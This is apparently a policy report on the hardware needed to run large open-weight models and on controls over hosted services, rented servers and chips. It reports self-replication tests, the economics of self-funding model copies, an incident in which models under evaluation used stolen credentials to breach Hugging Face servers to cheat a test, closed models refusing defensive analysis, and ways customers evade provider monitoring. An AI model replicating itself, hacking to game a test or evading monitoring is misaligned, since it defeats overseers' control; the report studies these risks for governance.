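The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have the skills to replicate themselves. It divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights out, starting the model on new hardware and keeping it running there. These steps are covered by 20 families of tasks, run in controlled environments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20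 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true of nine families.

The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at that time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) later reported a success rate of about 60 percent on its replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, so failures from 2025 are a poor guide to what would be difficult for current models.

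Running requirements matter here because copies cost money. A population of copies that pays its own way can only grow if:

> income per machine per month > cost per machine per month

Running a copy of K3 on a rented B300 server costs about $62,500 a month. If the server supports 16 agents, each must earn about $3,900 a month to cover that cost. Running a 30-billion-parameter model on one H100 costs about $2,000 a month, or roughly $50 for each of 40 agents. The smaller model could spread on much lower earnings, but it would probably be worse at earning money.

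Hijacked machines cost nothing, but few are large enough to run a model of K3's size. The exposed computers that SentinelLABS found mostly ran small models, and pooling them over the internet would be slow. A model as large as K3 would have to take over data-centre servers that cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, and whoever pays for them would probably notice that they had stopped doing their normal work. This argument weakens as smaller models become more capable, so the date for reassessing replication risk should depend on what small models can do as well as the largest ones.

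The attack on Hugging Face involved some of the same skills. OpenAI says its models carried it out during an evaluation. After gaining internet access, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face also found that the attackers' control system moved itself between public services. But taking data from a server is a much smaller job than loading more than a terabyte of weights onto one and keeping a model running there unnoticed.

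### What official documentation supplies

An assessor needs facts about the model to make these estimates. For open-weight models, these facts are usually in the model card. For closed models in the EU, the most relevant document is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The form has one field for the hardware required to use the model and another for the required software, both including versions. A developer that offers the model only through an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to a hosted model) should write "N/A" in the hardware field. The software field also accepts "N/A" where the question doesn't apply. "N/A" makes sense for customers, who need no special hardware to send a request, but someone assessing the risk of theft would want to know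 what hardware a thief would need to run the model.

The form also specifies who should receive each answer, such as downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products) or the AI Office (the EU body that supervises general-purpose models).

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Required software | No | No | Yes |
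| Technical means for integration, such as infrastructure and tools | No | No | Yes |
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Range for the number of parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computation used for inference, on a benchmark task | Yes | Yes | No |

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers should give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request the information intended for it and state a legal basis and purpose, and national authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The chapter encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information but doesn't require them to.

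The AI Office therefore doesn't receive the hardware field by default, even for models that people run themselves. It can request additional information that it needs for its tasks, and it can also calculate some of the hardware requirements itself. The form's example of a benchmark task is generating 100,000 tokens. For K3 this would take about 2.1 × 10^16 operations, and dividing by the number of tokens and then by two gives its 104 billion active parameters. An official can calculate the size of the weights from the exact parameter count and the number of bits per parameter. The form has no field for the number of bits, so an estimate could be four times too high if the official assumes 16 bits for a model stored at 4.

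Downstream providers get less precise information about size, because the highest range on the form is "more than one trillion". That range includes both a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, which takes 0.55 TB at 4 bits and fits on eight H100s, and one with five trillion, which needs sixteen B300s.

The form implements two lists in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the official text of the list for downstream providers, which covers how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, the number of parameters, and the infrastructure needed to build the model into a product. Annex XI, the list for authorities, also includes parameters and integration infrastructure, along with training computation and energy consumption. But the form marks the infrastructure field for downstream providers only. For authorities, it covers energy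 use during inference in terms of computation, because actual energy use depends on more than the model.

Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, while a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters would need about 56 trillion. Small models, which more people can run, are therefore less likely to come under the stricter rules.

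Those rules do take running requirements into account. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, developers should consider the computing resources available at inference time because they affect what a model can do and how well safeguards work. The chapter's list of risk sources includes access to computing power, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the release strategy, the risk of theft, and the number and capacity of potential attackers. It also lists self-replication as a capability to examine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers have to look at such factors as well as the model's capabilities.

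Two of the chapter's measures correspond closely to the last step of the procedure. A developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for judging the risk acceptable would no longer hold. If one reason is that nobody without a data centre can run the model, a good compressed version would be such a condition. The developer must also update its report when the model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets more inference computation. For its most capable models, it must normally report again at least every six months. That would be too slow for K3 if the early end of the three-to-twelve-month estimate proves right.

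### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Whether developers should publish powerful models became a political question in July 2026. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and on 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Four days later a group of companies responded with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list of signatories grew to 77, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

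The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. Open weights also prevent customers from becoming dependent on one supplier, and they give defenders models comparable to those attackers use. The letter also points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he considers dangerous open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones, because safeguarding them or monitoring their use is very difficult and nobody can withdraw weights after release. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks banning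 American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia and Dell, which also signed, sell hardware that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The letter and Amodei agree on more than the headlines suggested. The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They disagree mainly about who gains more from access. The letter predicts that defenders will, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. They also disagree about timing. Amodei wants tests before release, and the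 letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Because nobody can withdraw released weights, the model would stay available even after a harm had been demonstrated.

Hugging Face's experience is the best recent evidence for the letter's claim about defence. To reconstruct the attack, its team had to give an AI model large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The team completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left its systems.

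*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, says that a closed model caused the attack, other closed models failed to help, and an open model did help, which it presents as the reverse of the usual story. That is a fair description of the incident, but it doesn't show that open weights help defenders more in general. The attack didn't come from criminals with an open model, so it doesn't show how much damage they would do. The developer of a closed model could also have solved the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer refusals. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

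### Do high running requirements favour either side?

Few people can run K3, so a supporter of open release could argue that publishing it is safer than it sounds. This is partly true for harms that need many tokens, but the same hardware requirement also limits the benefits in the letter. A small university that can't afford eight B300s gets K3 from a third-party host, so it still depends on somebody else's computers, though it can choose among several hosts.

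High requirements can hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can often prepare slowly and choose when to begin, while the defender has to respond the same day. If each of Hugging Face's 17,000 events took 1,000 tokens to read, a server with eight B300s running K3 could process them in well under an hour, while the hobby machine would need 12 days. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether small companies would need an eight-B300 server to do the same analysis. Another replied that four of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. Their combined 512 GB of memory is enough for the model, which takes about 377 GB at 4 bits, but they would be much slower than a server.

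Amodei's point about monitoring is stronger for small models than for large ones. Almost nobody can monitor a 30-billion-parameter model running on home computers, but most people will use K3 through a host that can keep records. The exceptions are people who rent or own large servers, including the most capable attackers.

Released weights can't be withdrawn, which also matters differently for the two models. A much smaller model will probably match K3 long before K3 fits on a gaming card, so the permanence of K3's weights matters mainly for people who can run it soon after release. A small model has its full effect as soon as it is released. K3's release can still speed up the arrival of capable small models, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can distill K3 into a smaller model without asking Moonshot.

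### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue that a model adds little danger because people can already get similar help elsewhere. Their argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow, and this is a reasonable way to assess a single release. If people can already get an equally clear explanation of something from a dozen public models, withholding a new one would not protect anyone.

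The argument depends on what counts as an existing tool, which varies with the running requirements each user can meet. For a cloud company or a state, the baseline includes K3 and every other large open-weight model. For someone with one gaming graphics card, it includes models such as Qwen3.8 27B, but K3 hardly counts because it would run slowly or not at all. That person can use K3 through a host, but the host can observe what they do. A new 30-billion-parameter model that nearly matches K3 would therefore add almost nothing to what a state can do, but a great deal to what the owner of a gaming card can do in private.

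One exemption in the EU code doesn't account for this difference. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if at least one downloadable model is more capable. Suppose a developer has a closed 30-billion-parameter model that is slightly weaker than K3 but far better than any open model of its size. Read literally, the exemption frees the developer from any duty under that commitment to protect the weights. But a thief who published them would give millions of people with ordinary hardware an ability that they could previously use only through a host or on a rented server. A better rule would compare the model with downloadable models that need similar hardware.

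Timing affects marginal risk too. If a competitor would have published an equally capable model three months later, the marginal risk of the first release comes from those three months of earlier access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says sophisticated actors will obtain advanced capabilities whether or not governments restrict access. That is plausible for states, but less convincing for people who have neither the money for a server nor the skill to steal a model. Even a few months' delay also gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

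Applying the argument repeatedly also creates a problem. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the total risk from public models by no more than 5 percent. Each increase looks harmless, but 15 releases can double the risk, because every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Developers can cause the same increase without a regulator if each points to the others' latest release to justify its own.

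One remedy is to limit the total risk as well as each increase. The code's safety chapter does this in part by requiring developers to define capability levels and explain what risk they would accept at each. Assessments need a similar fixed limit for hardware. For example, an assessor could decide in advance that no model able to complete the break-in should run on a 32 GB card until defenders have had a set time to prepare, and then check every proposed release against that limit.

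## Placing controls on hosted services and rented computers

Anyone who lacks the hardware to run a large model has to use a developer's service, a third-party host or rented machines, and the supplier can set conditions in each case.

### What each supplier can see and refuse

| Supplier | Can log | Can infer | Can refuse | The customer can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Account, payment, internet address, token counts, prompts, outputs | Whether a person or an agent is at work, and often the purpose | One answer, one tool action, heavy use, a region, an account | Real identity, and a purpose spread over several accounts |
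| Host of an open-weight model | The same | The same, for the part of the work it receives | The same, but the customer can take the same model elsewhere | The same, and everything sent to other hosts |
| Company renting bare machines | Account, payment, hardware, hours, power, volume of network traffic | The rough size of the model, and perhaps which one it is | A booking or a whole account | Prompts, outputs, changes to the weights, purpose |

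A developer can see the most because prompts normally have to reach its machines in readable form. Encrypting the connection stops eavesdroppers, but Kakkad and colleagues point out that the machine running the model still receives the plain text.

A developer can often tell agents from people asking questions by looking at token counts, without reading the text. According to Ansari, Anthropic's service counts ordinary input, input written to or read from a cache, output and reasoning separately for each request. Agents use far more input per token of output than people asking questions do, and most of that input comes from the cache.

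A provider that hosts open-weight models can collect the same records, but a customer it refuses can go to a competitor. A customer can also split one job among several providers, so that each sees only a few harmless-looking pieces. In the network of independently owned computers that Kakkad and colleagues propose, each owner would see only some of the requests and may have no staff to look for misuse.

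Hosts may also serve models that someone has altered to remove their trained refusals. A filter is usually a separate program that reads the prompt or the output, so it keeps working on an altered model as long as the host leaves it on. Ansari likewise finds that fine-tuning (further training) defeats the controls inside a model, but that controls in the surrounding platform can survive.

A company that rents out bare machines typically can't read prompts, but it can still guess which model a customer will run. Kimi K3's released weights take 1.56 TB. If a newly booked server with eight B300s immediately downloads about that much from Hugging Face, the customer probably plans to run K3. The provider can see the size and source of the download even though the contents are encrypted. A customer who wants to hide the model can copy it from private storage instead, or add unrelated data to the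 download.

The provider may also notice what a model does. If an agent on the rented server scans or breaks into other networks, the connections come from the provider's IP addresses, and the victim can complain to the provider. To avoid this, a careful attacker would send the traffic through another machine.

### How the controls on a hosted service work

**Account identity** supports all the other controls, because a provider can only limit or suspend a customer it can recognise. Cloud companies normally ask for little identifying information. In 2021 comments to the US government, they described no standard set of customer data beyond an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule on customer identification. Developers sometimes ask for more. Under its privacy policy,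 Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

**Rate limits** cap how much one customer can use. OpenAI, for example, limits requests and tokens per minute and per day. If a provider allows 200,000 output tokens a day, the ten-million-token attack from the earlier sections would take 50 days with one account, but an attacker with 50 accounts could finish it in a day. The limit therefore works only as well as the identity check that stops one person from opening 50 accounts. Rate limits also don't prevent harms that need only a single answer of 5,000 tokens.

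**Content monitoring** can happen while the model is answering or afterwards. A filter can block an answer immediately, but it may miss a task that the customer has divided into innocent-looking parts. Finding such a task requires stored, searchable records. According to Ansari, Google keeps abuse-monitoring records for 90 days by default, and for 60 days when certain models, including Claude Mythos, are used in ways that could be either defensive or harmful. OpenAI's default is 30 days. An investigator who learns of an attack after six weeks could still find the records at Google but probably not at OpenAI, unless OpenAI had already flagged the account.

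**Regional restriction** can mean refusing customers in certain countries or keeping processing in one region. Providers judge a customer's country mainly from payment details and internet addresses, and a customer can disguise the address with a relay abroad. Regional processing settings record where a request entered the service and where the service sent it, but they don't prove which physical chip did the work.

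**Suspending an account** is most effective when the model is closed. The customer has no copy of the weights, so their work stops unless they can open another account.

### Which controls are ready to use

The most systematic assessment of these controls is Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring reports are true, and seven for enforcement. Ansari studied documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely and Amazon's more briefly, then rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

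Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated currently deployable, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The account-identity mechanism, for example, gets this rating although it falls short of a full know-your-customer check. Two more mechanisms could be ready in two or three years. One combines confidential computing with attestation. The other logs which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, to classify the work without storing the text. The chips already produce this information, but none of the four companies makes it available. It is uncertain how much the logs would reveal, because experts don't always specialize in distinct subjects.

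Two mechanisms need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one of them is mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The only mechanism Ansari calls speculative is oversight by measuring the energy each request uses.

A mechanism can be ready and still be easy to defeat. Ansari therefore also rated each one against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the service, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds an agent around it. The results for the main controls are:

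| Control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Token accounting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Output filtering | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Regional restriction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Suspension or off-switch | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Across all twenty mechanisms, 154 of the 240 combinations apply. Ansari rates 38 of these adequate (about a quarter), 68 partial and 48 inadequate. Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state. A deployer that runs the machines can switch off its own filters and falsify its own logs. The controls work best when the provider is honest and the threat comes from the customer.

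The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five. Their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but it falls to 0.53 if small and large disagreements count equally. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious about a mechanism that Ansari calls deployable, so adopting the second rater's view would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. The evidence also comes mostly from what large companies wrote about their own products in May 2026. It provides little information about small hosts of open-weight models, which a customer might turn to after a large company refused them.

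### From training runs to rented servers

Know-your-customer schemes for computing began as a way to watch training. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government work with industry in four areas:

1. Set a threshold of computing power that catches high-risk frontier development and spares everyone else, and adjust it over time.
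2. Give providers clear requirements for keeping records and reporting high-risk customers.
3. Build the government's own capacity to design, run and enforce the scheme.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

Heim and colleagues later developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles for computing providers. As securers, providers protect models and infrastructure. As record-keepers, they give governments information about who uses large amounts of computing power. As verifiers, they check what customers do, and as enforcers, they act against those who break the rules.

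These roles apply unevenly to inference. Securing matters just as much, since someone can steal weights from a server that only runs a model. Record-keeping still works for bookings, although there are many more to record. Verification is much weaker because a company that rents out bare machines usually can't check a customer's claim about which model is running.

Enforcement is also weaker, since an inference job is easy to move. A developer that loses access to tens of thousands of linked accelerators may need months to replace them, but a customer running K3 on one server can rent another and download the weights again in about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The customer loses only unsaved work and the KV cache, and the new server can rebuild the cache.

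The threshold is an even bigger problem. Running K3, at 208 billion operations per token, uses a tiny fraction of the 10^26 operations in the revoked US order on training runs:

| Work | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million output tokens from K3 | 2 × 10^18 | 1 part in 48 million |
| A thousand K3 agents for 30 days | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1 part in 9,200 |
| Eight accelerators at full speed for 30 days | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1 part in 4,800 |

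The last row assumes that each accelerator performs a thousand trillion operations a second, in which case the server would take about 400 years to reach the threshold. Newer chips and 4-bit arithmetic could cut this to a few decades. The first two rows count only output tokens. If the attack also used 77 input tokens for each output token, without caching, it would still reach only about 1 part in 600,000 of the threshold.

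The threshold would have to be about 145,000 times lower to cover one day's use of a server with eight accelerators. It would then also cover every company that rents such a server for a day to test a product. Egan and Heim want a threshold that covers dangerous projects and excludes others. This is possible for training because frontier runs are so much larger than ordinary ones, but a harmful inference job can be the same size as a harmless one.

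Identity checks don't need such a threshold, because a provider can verify everyone who books a large server, whatever they plan to do with it, and keep a record in case investigators need it later. This wouldn't warn anybody about an attack in progress, but it would make renting riskier for people who fear being caught. It might also slow down AI agents that try to rent machines for themselves, since models had trouble with identity checks, among other steps, in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 replication tests.

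### Telling training from inference without reading content

How well cloud companies can tell training from inference by patterns of activity depends on the size of the job.

A frontier training run is recognizable by its size and steady computing load, while a public chat service has connections from many users and is usually less busy at night. A single-server booking can't be a frontier training run, as the calculation above shows.

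On that one server, however, it is harder to tell whether the customer is running a model or fine-tuning one, for example to remove its refusals. The provider may be able to see from the chips' power draw how hard they are working, which gives a partial clue. One person using K3 on eight accelerators needs about 0.3 percent of their arithmetic capacity. A busy K3 service needs between a fifth and a half, depending on the chips' true speed, and training typically uses a third to a half. The provider can therefore easily distinguish a lightly used server from training, but may not be able to distinguish a busy one.

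The volume of network traffic doesn't settle the question either. A busy K3 server produces 21,000 tokens a second, which at about four characters per token is 84 kilobytes a second before overhead, less than a typical video call. Agents that run on the same machine as the model may produce almost no outside traffic until they act on another network.

Large jobs are also becoming harder to classify because many combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, which means much of a training run is inference. Distillation also begins with inference, which may take place months before the training and with another provider.

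Even a classifier that identified inference perfectly would help little against misuse on a single server. If a provider has 10,000 single-server bookings a month, of which 9,000 are inference and ten are harmful, the classifier still leaves it with 9,000 bookings to consider. Finding the harmful ones requires knowing who the customers are or what their models are doing.

### The law in December 2026

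In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed the closest thing the US has had to a general know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. It would have required US providers to verify foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. According to a law firm's summary, DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), the rule would have covered whole machines reserved for one client as well as shared ones. The government could also have restricted accounts linked to particular foreign people or countries with a record of malicious hacking.

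The proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with hacking. A foreign customer who only ran such a model would have gone through the identity check, but the provider would not have had to make a special report. The check would therefore have covered a foreign customer running a model on a single rented server, which a training threshold misses.

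The proposal never became a final rule, as far as public trackers show. Consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* listed no further step. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The training reports also depended on the order that set the 10^26 threshold, which has been revoked.

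A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for advanced chips in overseas data centres that give certain foreign companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives "training or running" advanced models as reasons for concern.

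The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The rule counts chip capacity rather than the size of a job, so nobody has to distinguish training from inference. The threshold still excludes small users. A server with eight H100s is about 1 percent of the threshold, and the 25 H100s that could run a thousand agents on a 30-billion-parameter model are about 3 percent.

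Splitting a large job over several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve the covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

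The rule also creates a know-your-customer duty. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre won't supply the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule more strictly and says the exporter is in that case presumed to know of a violation. It adds that checks may have to extend to a customer's customers, for example when a permitted company rents the chips and then provides a model to a Chinese company. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made some chip exports to China depend on "rigorous" checks by the recipient against unauthorised remote access.

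It is uncertain whether the bureau has the authority for all of this. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. It now maintains that its rules have barred renting restricted chips to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it assumed it needed one.

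That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already does for physical exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Some suppliers have already set their own limits. Mint relays a CNBC report that Nvidia won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

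The bill would give the bureau power to regulate, so it wouldn't by itself require a check on everyone who rents a server. The November rule doesn't require one either, and it doesn't cover a British or American criminal who rents eight B300s.

Other jurisdictions impose weaker duties or different ones. The EU AI Act's computing threshold applies to model developers and doesn't require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their machines. Ansari describes the UK's approach as still emerging and non-statutory, with nothing on inference. Since January 2023, China has required providers of AI services that generate or alter media to verify users' real identities, but that duty doesn't cover someone who runs open weights on a machine abroad.

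### Privacy and cost

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but objected to how much information it would collect. Providers would have had to ask Americans, too, for proof of their status to find out which customers were foreign. They would have stored foreign customers' contact and payment details and the time and internet address of every access. CDT argues in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that this conflicts with the principle of collecting as little data as possible, and perhaps with EU privacy law. It also argues that the automatic reports on training would have included customer details that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids providers to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

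A narrower scheme could address much of this objection. The provider could verify identity when a customer books a large server, keep the record for a limited time, and disclose it only through legal process. Investigators could still trace an attack to a customer, but the government would get no automatic warning. The lack of warning matters more for a training run that lasts months than for an attack that is over in a day.

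Content monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy because it covers what people write as well as who they are. Stored conversations can reach people the customer never expected, as the court order for twenty million ChatGPT conversations showed. A provider can reduce this risk by filtering text as it passes and storing nothing, but it then cannot notice a harmful project spread over weeks of harmless-looking requests. Storing only what a filter flags would be a reasonable compromise, although it depends on the filter flagging at least one part of the project.

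Cost was the other main complaint. The bureau accepted that some providers would face compliance costs, and commenters warned that foreign customers might move to providers in other countries. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal did not coherently define the services it covered and gave too little guidance on what would count as compliance. It also argued that the proposal did not account for how little some providers can find out about their users, a fair point about companies that sell through resellers.

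The relative cost of an identity check depends on the size of the booking. If a check costs the provider $20, that is about 1 percent of a day's rent for a server with eight B300s, but more than seven hours' rent for one H100 at October prices. Checking only large bookings would therefore be cheap and would affect fewer people.

Some commenters thought that capable criminals would evade any check. Some surely would, by using stolen documents, shell companies or careless resellers, but each of these methods takes money or skill and can leave evidence. Low-cost computing is a larger gap. A customer with a 30-billion-parameter model needs only one card, so a check on large bookings would miss them. If every rental company started asking for identification, they could buy the card instead.

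## Placing controls on chips

Someone who owns the hardware can run a model without a cloud company's permission, but they first have to get the chips. A government can decide who may buy them, as the US does with export controls. It can also require chip makers to build in a way to check or stop a chip after it is sold.

### Why limits on arithmetic miss inference

US export rules mostly rate chips by total processing performance, the measure of arithmetic speed used in the November rule on remote access. This measure suits training, which uses a chip's arithmetic units heavily. But decode, the stage when a model generates its output, depends on how fast a chip reads its memory, and a large model also needs plenty of memory and fast links between chips. A chipmaker can therefore satisfy a rule by cutting arithmetic speed without reducing memory speed, memory capacity or link speed.

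Nvidia did this with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The first US rules, from October 2022, limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. A year later the government replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is arithmetic speed divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Nvidia then released the H20 with low arithmetic speed and full-speed links. The table gives the makers' specifications for the H20 and four other chips.

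| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips | Export to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia H100 | about 16,000 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Possible with a licence |
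| AMD MI325X | just under 21,000 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | 896 GB/s | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia B300 | well above 21,000 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Licence normally refused |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic throughput but reads its memory faster. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits for one user, an H20 can produce at most 114 tokens a second and an H100 at most 96. The H20 is much slower at prefill, taking at least 9.5 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt, compared with 1.4 seconds on an H100. Software can recover some of that time. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reports that attention code Moonshot released with Kimi K3 made prefill on the H20 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as a baseline.

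The remote-access rule has the same weakness. Its threshold equals 750 H100s or, by the same measure, about 5,000 H20s. Together, the H20s would have eight times as much memory as the H100s and could read it eight times as fast.

The United States controls memory chips by bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, setting a limit on bandwidth per square millimetre that all current types of this memory exceed. The rule mainly affects Chinese accelerator makers such as Huawei, which have to put fast memory next to the chips they design. It doesn't cover memory already built into a finished accelerator, so every H20 that entered China contained 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

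### US rules from the H20 to December 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed, the properties that matter for inference. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* reports that the government reversed the ban within months.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its push to make its own, while withholding newer chips would keep the United States ahead.

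The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, officials now consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers. The Chinese data centre must also control who rents its chips, for inference as well as training.

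The bandwidth limit makes this rule better suited to inference than the older ones, but the rule doesn't limit memory capacity. Applicants only have to state how much memory a chip has. The rule names the MI325X as an example, and a single server with eight of them has about 2 TB of memory, compared with 1.1 TB for eight H200s. The MI325X server can therefore hold K3 as Moonshot released it, which the H200s can't.

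Few chips reached China under the new policy. The US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October. That would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each, the per-chip cost of an H100 server.

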